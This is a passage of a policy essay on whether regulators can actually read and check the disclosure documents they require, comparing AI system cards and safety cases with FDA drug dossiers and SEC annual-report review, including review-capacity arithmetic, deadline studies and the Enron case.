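# Can Overseers Read the Safety Documents They Require?

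## What it means to review a safety document

Disclosure-based oversight is regulation that works mainly by requiring a company to describe its risks and safeguards, rather than by prescribing the safeguards. Governments have long demanded documents from drug makers, banks and companies that sell shares, and they now demand them from developers of artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a California law of September 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety reports. Such rules assume there is an overseer whose job is to examine the document and act on it, whether a regulator, an outside assessor, an investor or a user.

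*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure rules, concludes that the rules make most sense where a company's interests differ from those of the people it deals with and the company knows more than they do. It also warns that readers' limited attention can change the effects economists would otherwise predict, sometimes radically.

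### Why governments chose disclosure for AI

The fullest official statement of the reasoning is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It was written by a group of academics after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked them for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. The report starts from the fact that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and what could go wrong, then looks at industries where companies had held that kind of knowledge before. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm from smoking while the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called climate projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies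 of the same motives, but they took from these cases a policy of "trust but verify", which means using developers' expertise, making them publish what they know, and having independent parties test their claims.

Disclosure also looked cheap. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it costs them comparatively little.

A further reason is that rules go out of date. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, pointed out that requiring specific safety tests or training techniques may fix in law a practice that developers outgrow, and that rules are slow to change. Regulators also know less than developers about which practices work. If developers must instead explain why their own methods suffice, the rule can stay the same while the methods change. But someone must then judge each explanation on its merits, which Buhl and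 colleagues described as resource-intensive and dependent on the reviewer's judgment. Disclosure therefore shifts much of the regulator's work from writing rules to examining documents.

Bommasani and colleagues wrote that transparency "is often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms". They also discussed the complaint that governments may practise "transparency washing", in which companies publish more and nothing else changes. They answered in part that governments need a concrete plan for analysing what companies disclose and basing decisions on it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites other scholars' blunter view that disclosure rules for AI are easy and inexpensive to adopt but may give consumers no protection they can act on.

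### System cards and safety cases

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its tested abilities, risks and safeguards. Publishing pre-release test results this way has become common practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking, the model's capacity to do AI research, and alignment, which means whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It also has chapters on the model's possible welfare and on its benchmark scores. The card is 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

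A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites have asked for such arguments for decades. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope (which system, and who has access to it), the objectives, the arguments and the evidence. In their example, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to elicit dangerous behaviour. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Good test results alone do not make a safety case, because its author must also explain why they are enough.

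### Filing, reading, checking and acting

The word "review" blurs four stages.

The developer first files the document, either by publishing it or by sending it to an authority. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish public system cards from the private periodic reports that developers owe to authorities under newer laws. A developer can often meet its legal duty by filing, before anyone has read the document.

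Reading a safety document means that a person checks the text for gaps, contradictions and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. Many people know a system card only through a digest. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) condenses the company's cards into short summaries and refers readers to the full card for the complete results, and *How scary is Claude Mythos?* summarizes 303 pages about that model for the public in 21 minutes. Digests spread the main findings widely, but their users can hardly notice what the digest's author left out.

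Checking means testing the document's claims against data, experiments or the system itself. Suppose a card reports that a model failed a test of some dangerous skill. A careful reader may notice that the test had only a dozen tasks, but somebody has to look at the tasks to discover that errors made half of them impossible to solve. Buhl and colleagues recommend that reviewers verify selected evidence, for instance by reproducing some capability tests, which requires access to the model as well as the text.

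Acting is whatever the overseer does as a result, such as refusing a licence, demanding another test, imposing a fine, warning the public, or deciding with reasons that nothing need change. Some overseers have little power to act. Buhl and colleagues describe a possible scheme in which regulators collect safety cases only for information and cannot penalise a developer or restrict a release. Timing matters too, because if a card appears on the day of a model's release, as California's law allows, the public will be using the model before an outside reader has finished the card.

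### The capacity arithmetic

Review capacity is the number of expert hours an overseer has for examining documents in a given period. The demand on it follows from a simple sum:

*Hours needed = number of documents × (words ÷ reading speed + checking hours per document)*

How useful those hours are to the overseer depends on two more quantities. Coverage is the share of received documents that anyone examines at all. The detection rate is the chance that an examination finds a serious fault when one exists.

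*Share of faults caught = coverage × detection rate*

The multiplication assumes the documents an overseer examines are about as faulty as the ones it doesn't examine. An overseer that can pick out the worst documents in advance will do better than the formula predicts.

Reading speed is the best-known number in estimating review time. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, so the widely repeated figure of 300 is too high. The Mythos Preview card has 244 pages at about 300 words a page, or some 73,000 words. At 240 words a minute, one person needs about five hours to read it once. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of roughly four to seven hours. Speed-reading does not solve this, since Brysbaert cites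 research that nobody can exceed 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

Five hours is probably too low an estimate for a serious reading, because statistical tables and charts take longer to read than prose. Few people are also experts in all of virology, hacking and the internal workings of language models. If four specialists each read the whole card, at five hours each, the review takes twenty hours of work.

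Even so, reading usually takes much less time than checking. In ten hours of checking, a reviewer might recalculate some figures and exchange questions with the developer. In a hundred hours, or two and a half working weeks, the reviewer could rerun a few tests. Six hundred hours, or fifteen weeks of one person's time, would be enough for some new experiments. The table applies these amounts to an imaginary office that receives twenty such documents a year and employs one reviewer for 1,600 hours. The detection rates are invented to show how the two formulas interact.

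| Checking hours per document | Total hours per document | Hours for 20 documents | Coverage with one reviewer | Detection rate (invented) | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 302 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 105 | 2,102 | 76% | 40% | 30% |
| 600 | 605 | 12,102 | 13% | 80% | 11% |

A reviewer who spends ten hours checking each document finishes all twenty by early spring but misses nine faults in ten. At 600 hours per document, the reviewer finds most of the faults in two or three documents and never opens the rest. Both policies catch nearly the same share of all the faults. An amount of time between the two works best here, but the ranking depends on the detection rate, so an office that doesn't know its own rate can't tell which policy to follow. The office would need about eight reviewers to spend 600 hours on each of the twenty documents.

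How much reviewers would gain by reading faster also depends on how long checking takes. Reading takes a third of the total time when checking takes ten hours, a twentieth when it takes 100, and less than a hundredth when it takes 600.

How much an hour of review achieves also depends on the reviewer's skills and access. Buhl and colleagues say a review body needs expertise in both AI and risk assessment, time to go into depth, powers to demand information, and access to the model. They think governments may have to pay higher salaries than usual to attract people with this expertise, and they name building this capacity as one of the main obstacles to using safety cases.

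### Whether an unread document can still do good

A safety document could be useful even if no overseer opens it, because writing it makes the company more careful, because false statements in it create liability, or because investigators can consult it after an accident. If any of these effects is strong, low coverage matters much less.

Writing a safety document can impose discipline, because people who must explain why a system is safe sometimes find that they cannot. Buhl and colleagues argue that an explicit argument exposes flaws in reasoning and gaps in testing. Loewenstein and colleagues discuss a related phenomenon, the "telltale heart effect", in which companies improve what they have to disclose even though the public mostly ignores the disclosures. For example, a restaurant chain that must print calorie counts may shrink its highest-calorie dishes even though most diners ignore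 the counts. The effect seems to depend on companies expecting somebody to look, and it could fade once they learn that nobody does.

Good evidence that drafting disciplines a company would be records of it adding a test, fixing a safeguard or delaying a release because the drafting had revealed a problem. It would also help to find that companies under a new disclosure duty changed their practices more than similar companies outside it. Evidence against discipline would be that companies revised their documents without changing their practices. There is some reason to expect this. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the forms in which vendors describe AI products to public agencies, cites interviews showing that worries about competitors, lawsuits and reputation influence what people write in AI documentation. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence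 that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Liability works through the company's lawyers. Under the California law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted reasonable statements made in good faith. Since the penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, one violation can cost at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The damage to a company's reputation might well be worse. Liability reduces the need for official readers, but someone, such as an employee, a rival or a journalist, still has to read the documents and notice that a statement is false.

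Liability for what they publish may also lead companies to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the safest course for a company is now to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a guess, but it can be tested. If the liability argument is right, there should be lawsuits or settlements that rest on statements in filed documents, and companies should be correcting claims before publication. The argument would be weaker if years passed without a single case, or if documents grew vaguer once penalties applied.

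Finally, the document may serve as a record. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case in hindsight to judge whether a developer was negligent. The history of tobacco illustrates both the value of such records and how long it can take for them to matter. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had existed since the 1950s. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the companies knew, and the 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. But the most damaging papers were internal ones that no regulator had asked for. The case for filed documents as records would be stronger if accident investigations had used them to establish what a company knew, and safer practice had followed. It would be weaker if investigators usually found the documents too general and relied on internal emails instead. And where the harm is irreversible,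 as Bommasani and colleagues think some harms from AI could be, a good record can help only to prevent the next accident.

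## Drug approval dossiers at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a drug maker's evidence before the company may sell the drug, so finding a fault in the file can still prevent harm. The company submits this evidence in a new drug application, which contains clinical trial results, pharmacology and toxicology data, details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and a draft label. Makers of biological products such as vaccines file a close equivalent, the biologics license application. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency accepted 157 of these applications for review and approved 143, according to its *FY 2025 Real Time Report*.

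An application can exceed 100,000 pages (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*), about 400 times the length of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If the pages were ordinary prose at 300 words each, one person would need about 2,100 hours to read them once, more than a year of full-time work. Many of the pages are tables and patient records that nobody reads from start to finish. The FDA handles such a file by dividing it among specialists and analyzing the data as well as reading the text.

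### From filing to decision

The steps appear in *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), a report on the FDA's drug center by the Office of Inspector General of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. The report's figures date from around 2001.

The FDA has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency can refuse to file it, which saves reviewers' time and leaves the company to repair the application and resubmit it. The drug center refused 17 percent of applications in 1993 but only 4 percent in fiscal year 2000. Applications may have improved, because the FDA was giving companies more advice on preparing them. But reviewers also thought the agency accepted some applications it should have turned away, and one called it a "victim of its own kindness". Once the agency accepts a poor application, its staff must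 document the deficiencies and advise the company on what to fix. Nine in ten of the reviewers surveyed spent time reorganizing companies' data, and reviewers complained of missing information, inconsistent tables and large amounts of irrelevant material.

An accepted application goes to a review division that specializes in the relevant kind of treatment. Physicians, pharmacologists, statisticians and chemists each evaluate the part in their field, and a second reviewer from the same discipline checks each one's work. The team meets throughout the review to compare findings.

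Reviewers also do their own analyses. Companies submit databases with thousands of individual patient records, and since the drug center began accepting electronic applications in 1999, reviewers have been able to run calculations on them without asking the company to do it. Suppose a company reports that patients on its drug had no more heart attacks than patients on a placebo. A statistician with the records can count the heart attacks again, see what happened to patients who dropped out, and try a stricter or looser definition of a heart attack. None of this is possible with a summary table. (The FDA has also given its staff a language model, Elsa, which can help with the reading.)

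Reviewers ask the company for missing information and for clarification when something is unclear. The drug center approved 15 drugs with new active ingredients in fiscal year 2001, and the companies had sent 679 amendments to those 15 applications. Eleven of the applications had an amendment large enough to extend the review deadline, and none of the eleven was approved in the first round.

Inspectors visit the factories that will make the drug. They may also visit a sample of the clinics that ran the trials to verify the data in the application. A clinic that invented patients could produce consistent records, so even a very good reader of the application may miss the fraud.

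For some drugs the agency also consults an advisory committee of outside scientists, which usually meets in public and votes on what the FDA should do. The vote doesn't bind the agency. Near the end of the review, the company and the FDA negotiate the label. The agency must approve every part of it, including the doses and the warnings. A senior official then approves the drug or tells the company what is preventing approval. The company can revise its application and resubmit it.

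### Why the review goes deep

The FDA's strongest advantage is that a company cannot sell a drug without the agency's approval, so a company that ignores a reviewer's question only delays its own product. An AI developer that publishes a system card on the day of release has no comparable reason to answer a reader who finds a gap in it.

The rule also ensures that every application gets a review, because a drug cannot be sold without one, so only the detection rate is uncertain.

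The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviews and spend the money on speeding them up. In fiscal year 2000, the drug center spent $187 million on reviewing new drug applications, including $86 million from fees. By 2002, fees paid for about 700 of the center's employees, and Congress paid for another 750. The center accepted 97 new drug applications in 2001, or about one for every 15 employees. The employees also reviewed trial designs and changes to drugs already on sale, among other work. If they spent only a fifth of their time on new applications, each application would still have received about 4,800 hours, eight times as many as the heaviest review in the arithmetic for an imaginary AI office.

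Advising companies took up a good part of the remaining staff time. The center held 1,021 formal meetings with companies in fiscal year 2001, mostly before the companies had submitted an application, and the FDA estimated that a typical meeting took between 124 and 543 hours of staff time. At 1,600 working hours a year, this comes to between 79 and 346 full-time employees. The meetings probably saved some work later, because a gap in testing is much easier to close before a trial than after it. In one meeting, FDA staff urged a company to test all the participants in a trial for toxicity, not just a sample as it had planned.

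Researchers disagree about how much the extra staff explain the faster reviews that followed the 1992 law. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed the studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*. A 2003 study found that approval came 3.3 months sooner for every 100 staff the agency added, and that the source of the money made little difference. A 2004 study found that user fees cut review times by 34 percent even after allowing for the added resources, which suggests that the new deadlines changed behavior too.

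Senior officials can overrule even a thorough review. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug center approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, over the objections of the agency's scientific reviewers and after an advisory committee also voted against it. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its advisory committee's recommendation. A congressional inquiry found that the agency had collaborated inappropriately with the manufacturer.

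### The deadlines and the 2003 survey

In return for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines, which have since appeared in proposals for government testing of AI models. By fiscal year 2002, the agency's goal was to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months. The limit was six months for priority applications, which are for drugs that would significantly improve on existing ones. No law forces the FDA to meet these goals, but Congress considers its record when the fees come up for renewal, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explained. In 2008 the fees covered about half of a $680 million review budget, so the FDA would risk losing money that pays its reviewers if it were often late.

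The law sped up approvals. The median time to approve a standard drug with a new active ingredient fell from 27 months in 1993 to 19 months in 2001.

The inspector general surveyed all the drug center's reviewers and division directors about how the pace of review affected their work. About 47 percent responded, 401 people in all. Of these, 58 percent thought six months was too short for a priority review, and 25 percent thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Among respondents with at least five years at the agency, 40 percent said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, scientific review, mainly for lack of time. Eighteen percent said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality.

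The HHS Office of Inspector General wrote that it had seen no sign of harm to patients but had not looked for any, so its statement is weak evidence about whether patients were harmed. Reviewers said in interviews that they did not believe they were ignoring key data to meet the deadlines. Most respondents trusted the agency's final decisions, though more trusted its judgment on whether drugs work (78 percent) than on whether they are safe (64 percent).

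More than half the staff did not reply, and those with complaints may have been more eager to answer, or too busy to do so. An internal survey by the drug center is less prone to this bias because it drew a random sample of 188 reviewers and 72 percent of them responded. A third of the respondents did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. Neither survey could measure the detection rate, because reviewers who run out of time can't know what the analyses they skipped would have found.

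The drug center's own figures show similar rates of safety withdrawals before and after user fees began. Companies withdrew, for safety reasons, 2.5 percent of the new active ingredients submitted in the ten years before the fees and 2.8 percent of those submitted in the ten years after. But many of the later drugs had been on sale for only a few years when the center counted, so the comparison missed later withdrawals, including those of the painkillers Vioxx in 2004 and Bextra in 2005.

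### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and colleagues looked directly for harm in a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 14 percent of those approved in the last two months before the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

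FDA officials disputed Carpenter's data and could not reproduce his numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that one official said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's data, fewer than a third were approved then, so the two sides evidently classified drugs differently. Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug center, told reporters that the FDA "won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News, and said it could always deny approval if safety was in question.

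In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* quotes Carpenter's admission that the team had missed "four or five of the black box warnings", along with a countercharge that the FDA had missed many too. The table's counts of drugs with problems are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
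|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% of 97 (about 14 drugs) | 3% of 216 (about 6 drugs) |
| July 2008, corrected | 15% of 88 (about 13 drugs) | 5% of 226 (about 11 drugs) |

After the correction, the near-deadline drugs had three times the problem rate of the others, down from almost five times. A few missed warnings changed the ratio this much because only about two dozen drugs had problems at all. The corrected gap is still too wide to be explained by chance alone.

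A bigger difficulty than chance is that drugs with worrying or ambiguous data take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline undecided. They are also more likely to cause problems later. The same pattern would therefore appear even if reviewers examined every such drug with great care. Carpenter argued that the deadline pushes reviewers to decide before they have resolved their doubts, and both explanations may be partly right.

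A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that decisions clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the follow-up contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding the variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the rebuttal came partly from the agency under criticism. Little independent research is available to settle the dispute. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 empirical studies of what besides clinical evidence influences FDA approvals. Carpenter led five of them, and ten of the 15 mainly measured how fast the agency decided.

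### December approvals

Cohen and colleagues looked for rushed approvals around dates that have nothing to do with how difficult a drug is to review. They studied 3,312 US applications approved between 1980 and 2016 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8 percent would fall in each month, but December had 15 percent of them in the United States and 21 percent abroad. Approvals also bunched in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

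Cohen and colleagues concluded that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break in the calendar. Official deadlines do not explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries, at 300 days for a regular review in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan. Annual reporting does not explain it either. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, so an official who wanted a good annual total would hurry in September.

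They then compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year to see whether those approved in these surges did more harm. December approvals had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects, in both the United States and the European Union. When December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, US reports per December drug rose by a further 10 percent.

Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than other drugs in their chemistry or biological targets, and had not been under review for unusually long. Drugs submitted in the months that lead to December deadlines, February for regular applications and June for priority ones, were also no more harmful than others, as they might be if companies timed weak applications to come due in December. These tests make the December result harder to attribute to riskier drugs than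 Carpenter's is. A difficult drug may take longer to review and so be approved near its own deadline, but there is no particular reason for its approval to fall in December.

The measure of harm is weak because doctors, patients and companies submit the reports, and a widely used drug collects more of them than a rarely used one. Cohen and colleagues used US data on drug use to adjust for this, and the result held. The strictest US estimate for December is only marginally significant, although the European one is firmer. Cohen and colleagues also could not see when agencies rejected drugs, so they could not tell whether officials hurry refusals too. They suspected that haste favors approval because an approval is visible output, while nobody sees the harm a refusal prevents.

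Cohen and colleagues also estimated a death toll. About 77 drugs a year win approval in December in the US and EU together, and an average drug attracts around 1,200 reports. Twenty percent more reports per drug would add about 18,500 a year. In the US, 7.6 percent of reports concern a death, which implies about 1,400 deaths, and other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000. The estimate assumes that better review would have prevented every extra reported death. A report records a suspicion, so the estimate is best read as a rough guide to scale. They acknowledged that they could not measure the benefits of hastier review. If regulators are usually too cautious, it could help more patients than it hurts, though that would be a reason to relax standards all year.

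They proposed two remedies. The first would cap an agency's approvals in any month at twice its monthly average over the preceding eleven months. By their figures, this would hardly affect the FDA, whose average December falls just under the limit, but it would restrict approvals in other countries. The second is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved during a rush period would wait for one more evaluation, in early January for instance, before going on sale. This would delay patients' access by a few weeks at most. However, the extra evaluation would need the same scarce reviewers. A fresh team would probably do it better, since officials who have just approved a drug may be slow to find fault with their own decision.

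### Fewer staff, and deadlines mostly met

The FDA lost a large part of its workforce in 2025, when the Trump administration cut the federal government. *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that the drug center ended the fiscal year with a net loss of 1,093 employees, after gaining 259 the year before, and that the center for biological products lost 224. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The drug center also had about 700 vacancies in 2016, when KFF Health News' *FDA's Drug Approval Team Copes With 700 Unfilled Jobs* described candidates taking other work while they waited for an offer. But the center was trying to grow then, whereas after 2025 it had to replace experienced reviewers.

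The FDA mostly met its review deadlines. For applications and other submissions received in fiscal year 2024, it met all ten of its review goals, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025. For those received in fiscal year 2025, it was meeting eight of the ten goals at the end of September 2025 and could no longer meet the other two. All its decisions so far on applications for drugs with a new active ingredient had been on time.

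These figures are too early to show much about the effects of the staff losses. The cuts accelerated in April 2025, and a decision on a standard application submitted that month would not have been due until early 2026. At the end of September 2025, the agency was still reviewing 1,672 of the year's submissions.

Meeting a deadline shows that the agency answered in time, but not how many analyses the statistician reran or whether anyone visited the clinics. A rushed refusal meets the goal as well as a careful approval does. The first-cycle approval rate is a slightly better sign of how thorough reviews are. The FDA approved 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard ones from fiscal year 2024 in the first cycle, so reviewers were still withholding approval from roughly a quarter to a third of applications at that stage. A sharp drop in the share denied first-cycle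 approval while staff were leaving would be worrying if the applications had not improved.

An agency short of time will probably first cut work that has no review deadline, and there are some signs of this at the FDA. For fiscal year 2024, it met all its review goals but only 25 of its 32 goals for meetings, replies and notices to companies. *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), an article in the trade publication BioCentury, reported that eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials said departures were slowing contact with the agency and making its advice worse. Most of the article's sources stayed anonymous for fear of harming their dealings with the agency, so outsiders can't easily check their accounts. If the accounts are right, the damage will appear years later, when badly designed trials reach the FDA.

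The FDA's use of advisory committees has been declining for longer. FDA managers told the inspector general in 2003 that the deadlines discouraged them from calling meetings, each of which took about two months to plan and hold. By 2021 only 6 percent of newly approved drugs had gone before a committee, down from 59 percent in 2011, according to a study that Forrest and colleagues cite. They suggest that the agency may also hold fewer meetings because it prefers to avoid independent scrutiny of controversial decisions.

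In 2003 the FDA had no estimates of how long its reviewers spent on different tasks. It now reports to Congress the average staff hours for each type of application, so a drop in the time spent on reviews would be visible even if they still finished on schedule. To learn how many faults its reviewers miss, the agency would need another check, such as having a second team review a random sample of decided applications without knowing the first team's conclusions.

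## Company filings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees companies that sell shares or bonds to the American public. Congress created it after the stock market crash of 1929, on the principle that investors should have basic facts about a security before they buy it. The SEC requires companies to describe themselves truthfully and leaves investors to judge whether a company is a good investment, whereas the FDA itself decides whether a drug is good enough to sell.

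A company's main filing is its annual report, Form 10-K, which describes its business and the risks it faces, presents its audited financial statements with explanatory notes, and discusses its results. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that the median report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. Discussion of risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets at market prices accounted for nearly all the growth, and new rules explained most of it. Filings have become longer still since 2015, partly because of cybersecurity rules, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

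At 240 words a minute, a 50,000-word report takes about three and a half hours to read. More than 7,400 companies report regularly to the SEC. At that pace, sixteen people working full time could read one annual report from each company every year, but checking whether the reports are right takes far more work.

### The staff review and the comment letter

Accountants and lawyers in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance review the filings, in offices organized by industry. In most reviews, an accountant checks whether the financial statements and related passages follow accounting standards and disclosure rules. Only a few reviews cover the whole report. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs staff report on why nobody stopped the energy company's fraud, quotes an SEC employee who called the process a "desk audit". Reviewers use what they can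 learn without leaving their desks, such as news stories and analysts' reports.

A reviewer may ask how a company decides when to record a sale, but doesn't look at the sales themselves. If a company lies about its revenue, the reviewer will probably miss it. The SEC relies on the company's auditor, an outside accounting firm that the company pays, to test a sample of the transactions behind the figures.

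When a passage is unclear or seems to break a rule, SEC staff send the company a comment letter. In July 2025 they asked the chipmaker Nvidia why it had left a $4.5 billion inventory charge out of the adjusted profit figures published beside its official ones. SEC guidance forbids companies to leave normal, recurring costs out of such figures. Nvidia replied nine days later that the charge was unprecedented. The US government had begun requiring export licenses for a chip designed for China, and the chip had little use elsewhere. Soon afterward, Nvidia disclosed that it had sold about $650 million worth of the chip to a customer outside China. *SEC Comment Letters Are Still Telling Even as Volume Falls* (National Law Review, 2026) says that the sale did not fundamentally undermine Nvidia's argument, but that it showed how much these decisions depend on judgment.

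After such an exchange, a company may amend its report, promise to change future reports, or persuade the staff that no change is needed. The SEC later publishes the correspondence on EDGAR, its online database of filings.

SEC reviewers have less leverage than their counterparts at the FDA, because a company needs no approval for its annual report. In September 1998 the staff sent Enron 15 comments, and almost four months later Enron had not answered. Enron then filed to sell new securities, which required the SEC's clearance. The staff said they would withhold clearance until Enron dealt with the comments, and Enron replied two days after the filing.

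### Enron and the three-year rule

Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, at the time the largest American company ever to do so. The SEC had not reviewed any of its annual reports since the one for 1997. The agency aimed to review every company's annual report at least once every three years, but in fiscal year 2001 the staff reviewed only 2,280 of the 14,600 they received, and more than half of all companies had gone three years without a review. The staff gave priority to companies selling shares to the public for the first time, and the number of those filings they examined rose from 805 in 1995 to 1,350 in 2000.

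SEC staff finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999 and counted three years from then, so the next review was not due until 2002. In August 2001, press articles about Enron's accounting led the staff to mark its next annual report for review, but Enron collapsed before filing it.

A reviewer who read Enron's report for 2000 would have found much to question. Note 16 has seven paragraphs on deals with an unnamed "related party". In one deal, Enron sold unused fiber-optic capacity for $100 million and recorded a gross margin of $67 million. Readers had to consult a different filing to learn that a senior officer involved in these deals was Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Everyone the Senate staff consulted agreed that such transactions generally deserve further questions.

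But Enron filed that report only in April 2001, so a review at the normal pace could have done little more than hasten the collapse. The SEC had also reviewed Enron's report for 1997, a year in which the company's accounts contained inaccurate and probably fraudulent figures, but its 15 comments had almost nothing to do with those figures. An accounting expert who later read the report for the Senate staff found it "murky" but saw no sign of fraud on its face.

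The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the three-year goal a legal requirement. The SEC interprets the law as requiring one review in any three consecutive government fiscal years, which run from October to September. A company reviewed at the start of one fiscal year can therefore wait almost four years for its next review. Under this interpretation, the SEC could have waited until September 2002 to review Enron, ten months after the bankruptcy. The law also requires the SEC to consider certain risk factors when deciding which companies to review more often, and Enron's size alone might have led to an earlier review.

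### Twenty-five companies for each employee

The best recent account of the workload is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), an audit of reviews that staff completed in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The table compares its figures with those the Senate committee collected after Enron. The comparison is rough because the earlier staff count covers the whole division and the two reports may count companies differently.

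| | Around fiscal 2001 | Fiscal 2023 and 2024, yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | more than 17,000 | more than 7,400 |
| Employees | about 330 | just under 300 |
| Annual reports reviewed | 2,280 | about 3,350 |
| Share reviewed in a year | 16% | about 45% |

Yearly coverage has almost tripled, mainly because there are about half as many reports to review. The SEC met the three-year rule in both years. The rule requires about 2,470 reviews a year, or eight per employee, and the SEC completed about eleven per employee.

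If 300 employees each work 1,600 hours a year, they work 480,000 hours in total. Besides the annual reports, they reviewed nearly 1,700 filings a year about share sales, mergers and other transactions. Divided equally among all the reviews, their time comes to about 95 hours per review. The true figure must be lower, because the 300 include managers and support staff, and employees also screen thousands of transaction filings that they decide not to review. Even 95 hours is a fiftieth of the time the FDA could have spent on a new drug application in 2001.

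The inspector general's auditors tested how well the staff recorded their work, not how many errors the staff caught. In a sample of 43 annual report reviews, only about 40 percent of the files showed how much of the report the reviewer had planned to cover. The sample was small and not drawn at random, so the 40 percent figure is approximate. Only one of the nine industry offices consistently noted why it had picked companies for extra reviews. The law names six factors to consider in that choice, but the internal guidance, in draft since May 2017, covered only one. Poor records don't prove that the reviews were poor, but they leave supervisors unable to tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

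The program was also losing people. Since February 2025, 27 of its 299 employees had left or agreed to leave, and more than a third had been eligible for regular or early retirement. The inspector general recommended that managers consider a plan for prioritizing work if staff numbers fell sharply, and they agreed to do so.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers have estimated the SEC's detection rate, which nobody has done for the FDA. Companies that find a significant error in past accounts must correct it in a restatement, so an outsider can compare what a reviewer asked about with what later turned out to be wrong. Matthew Kubic, an accounting researcher, did this for reviews that had produced a comment letter. Kubic counted a review as a catch if it led to the restatement and as a miss if somebody else found the error later. The detection rate is the number of reviews that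 caught an error divided by the number that could have caught one.

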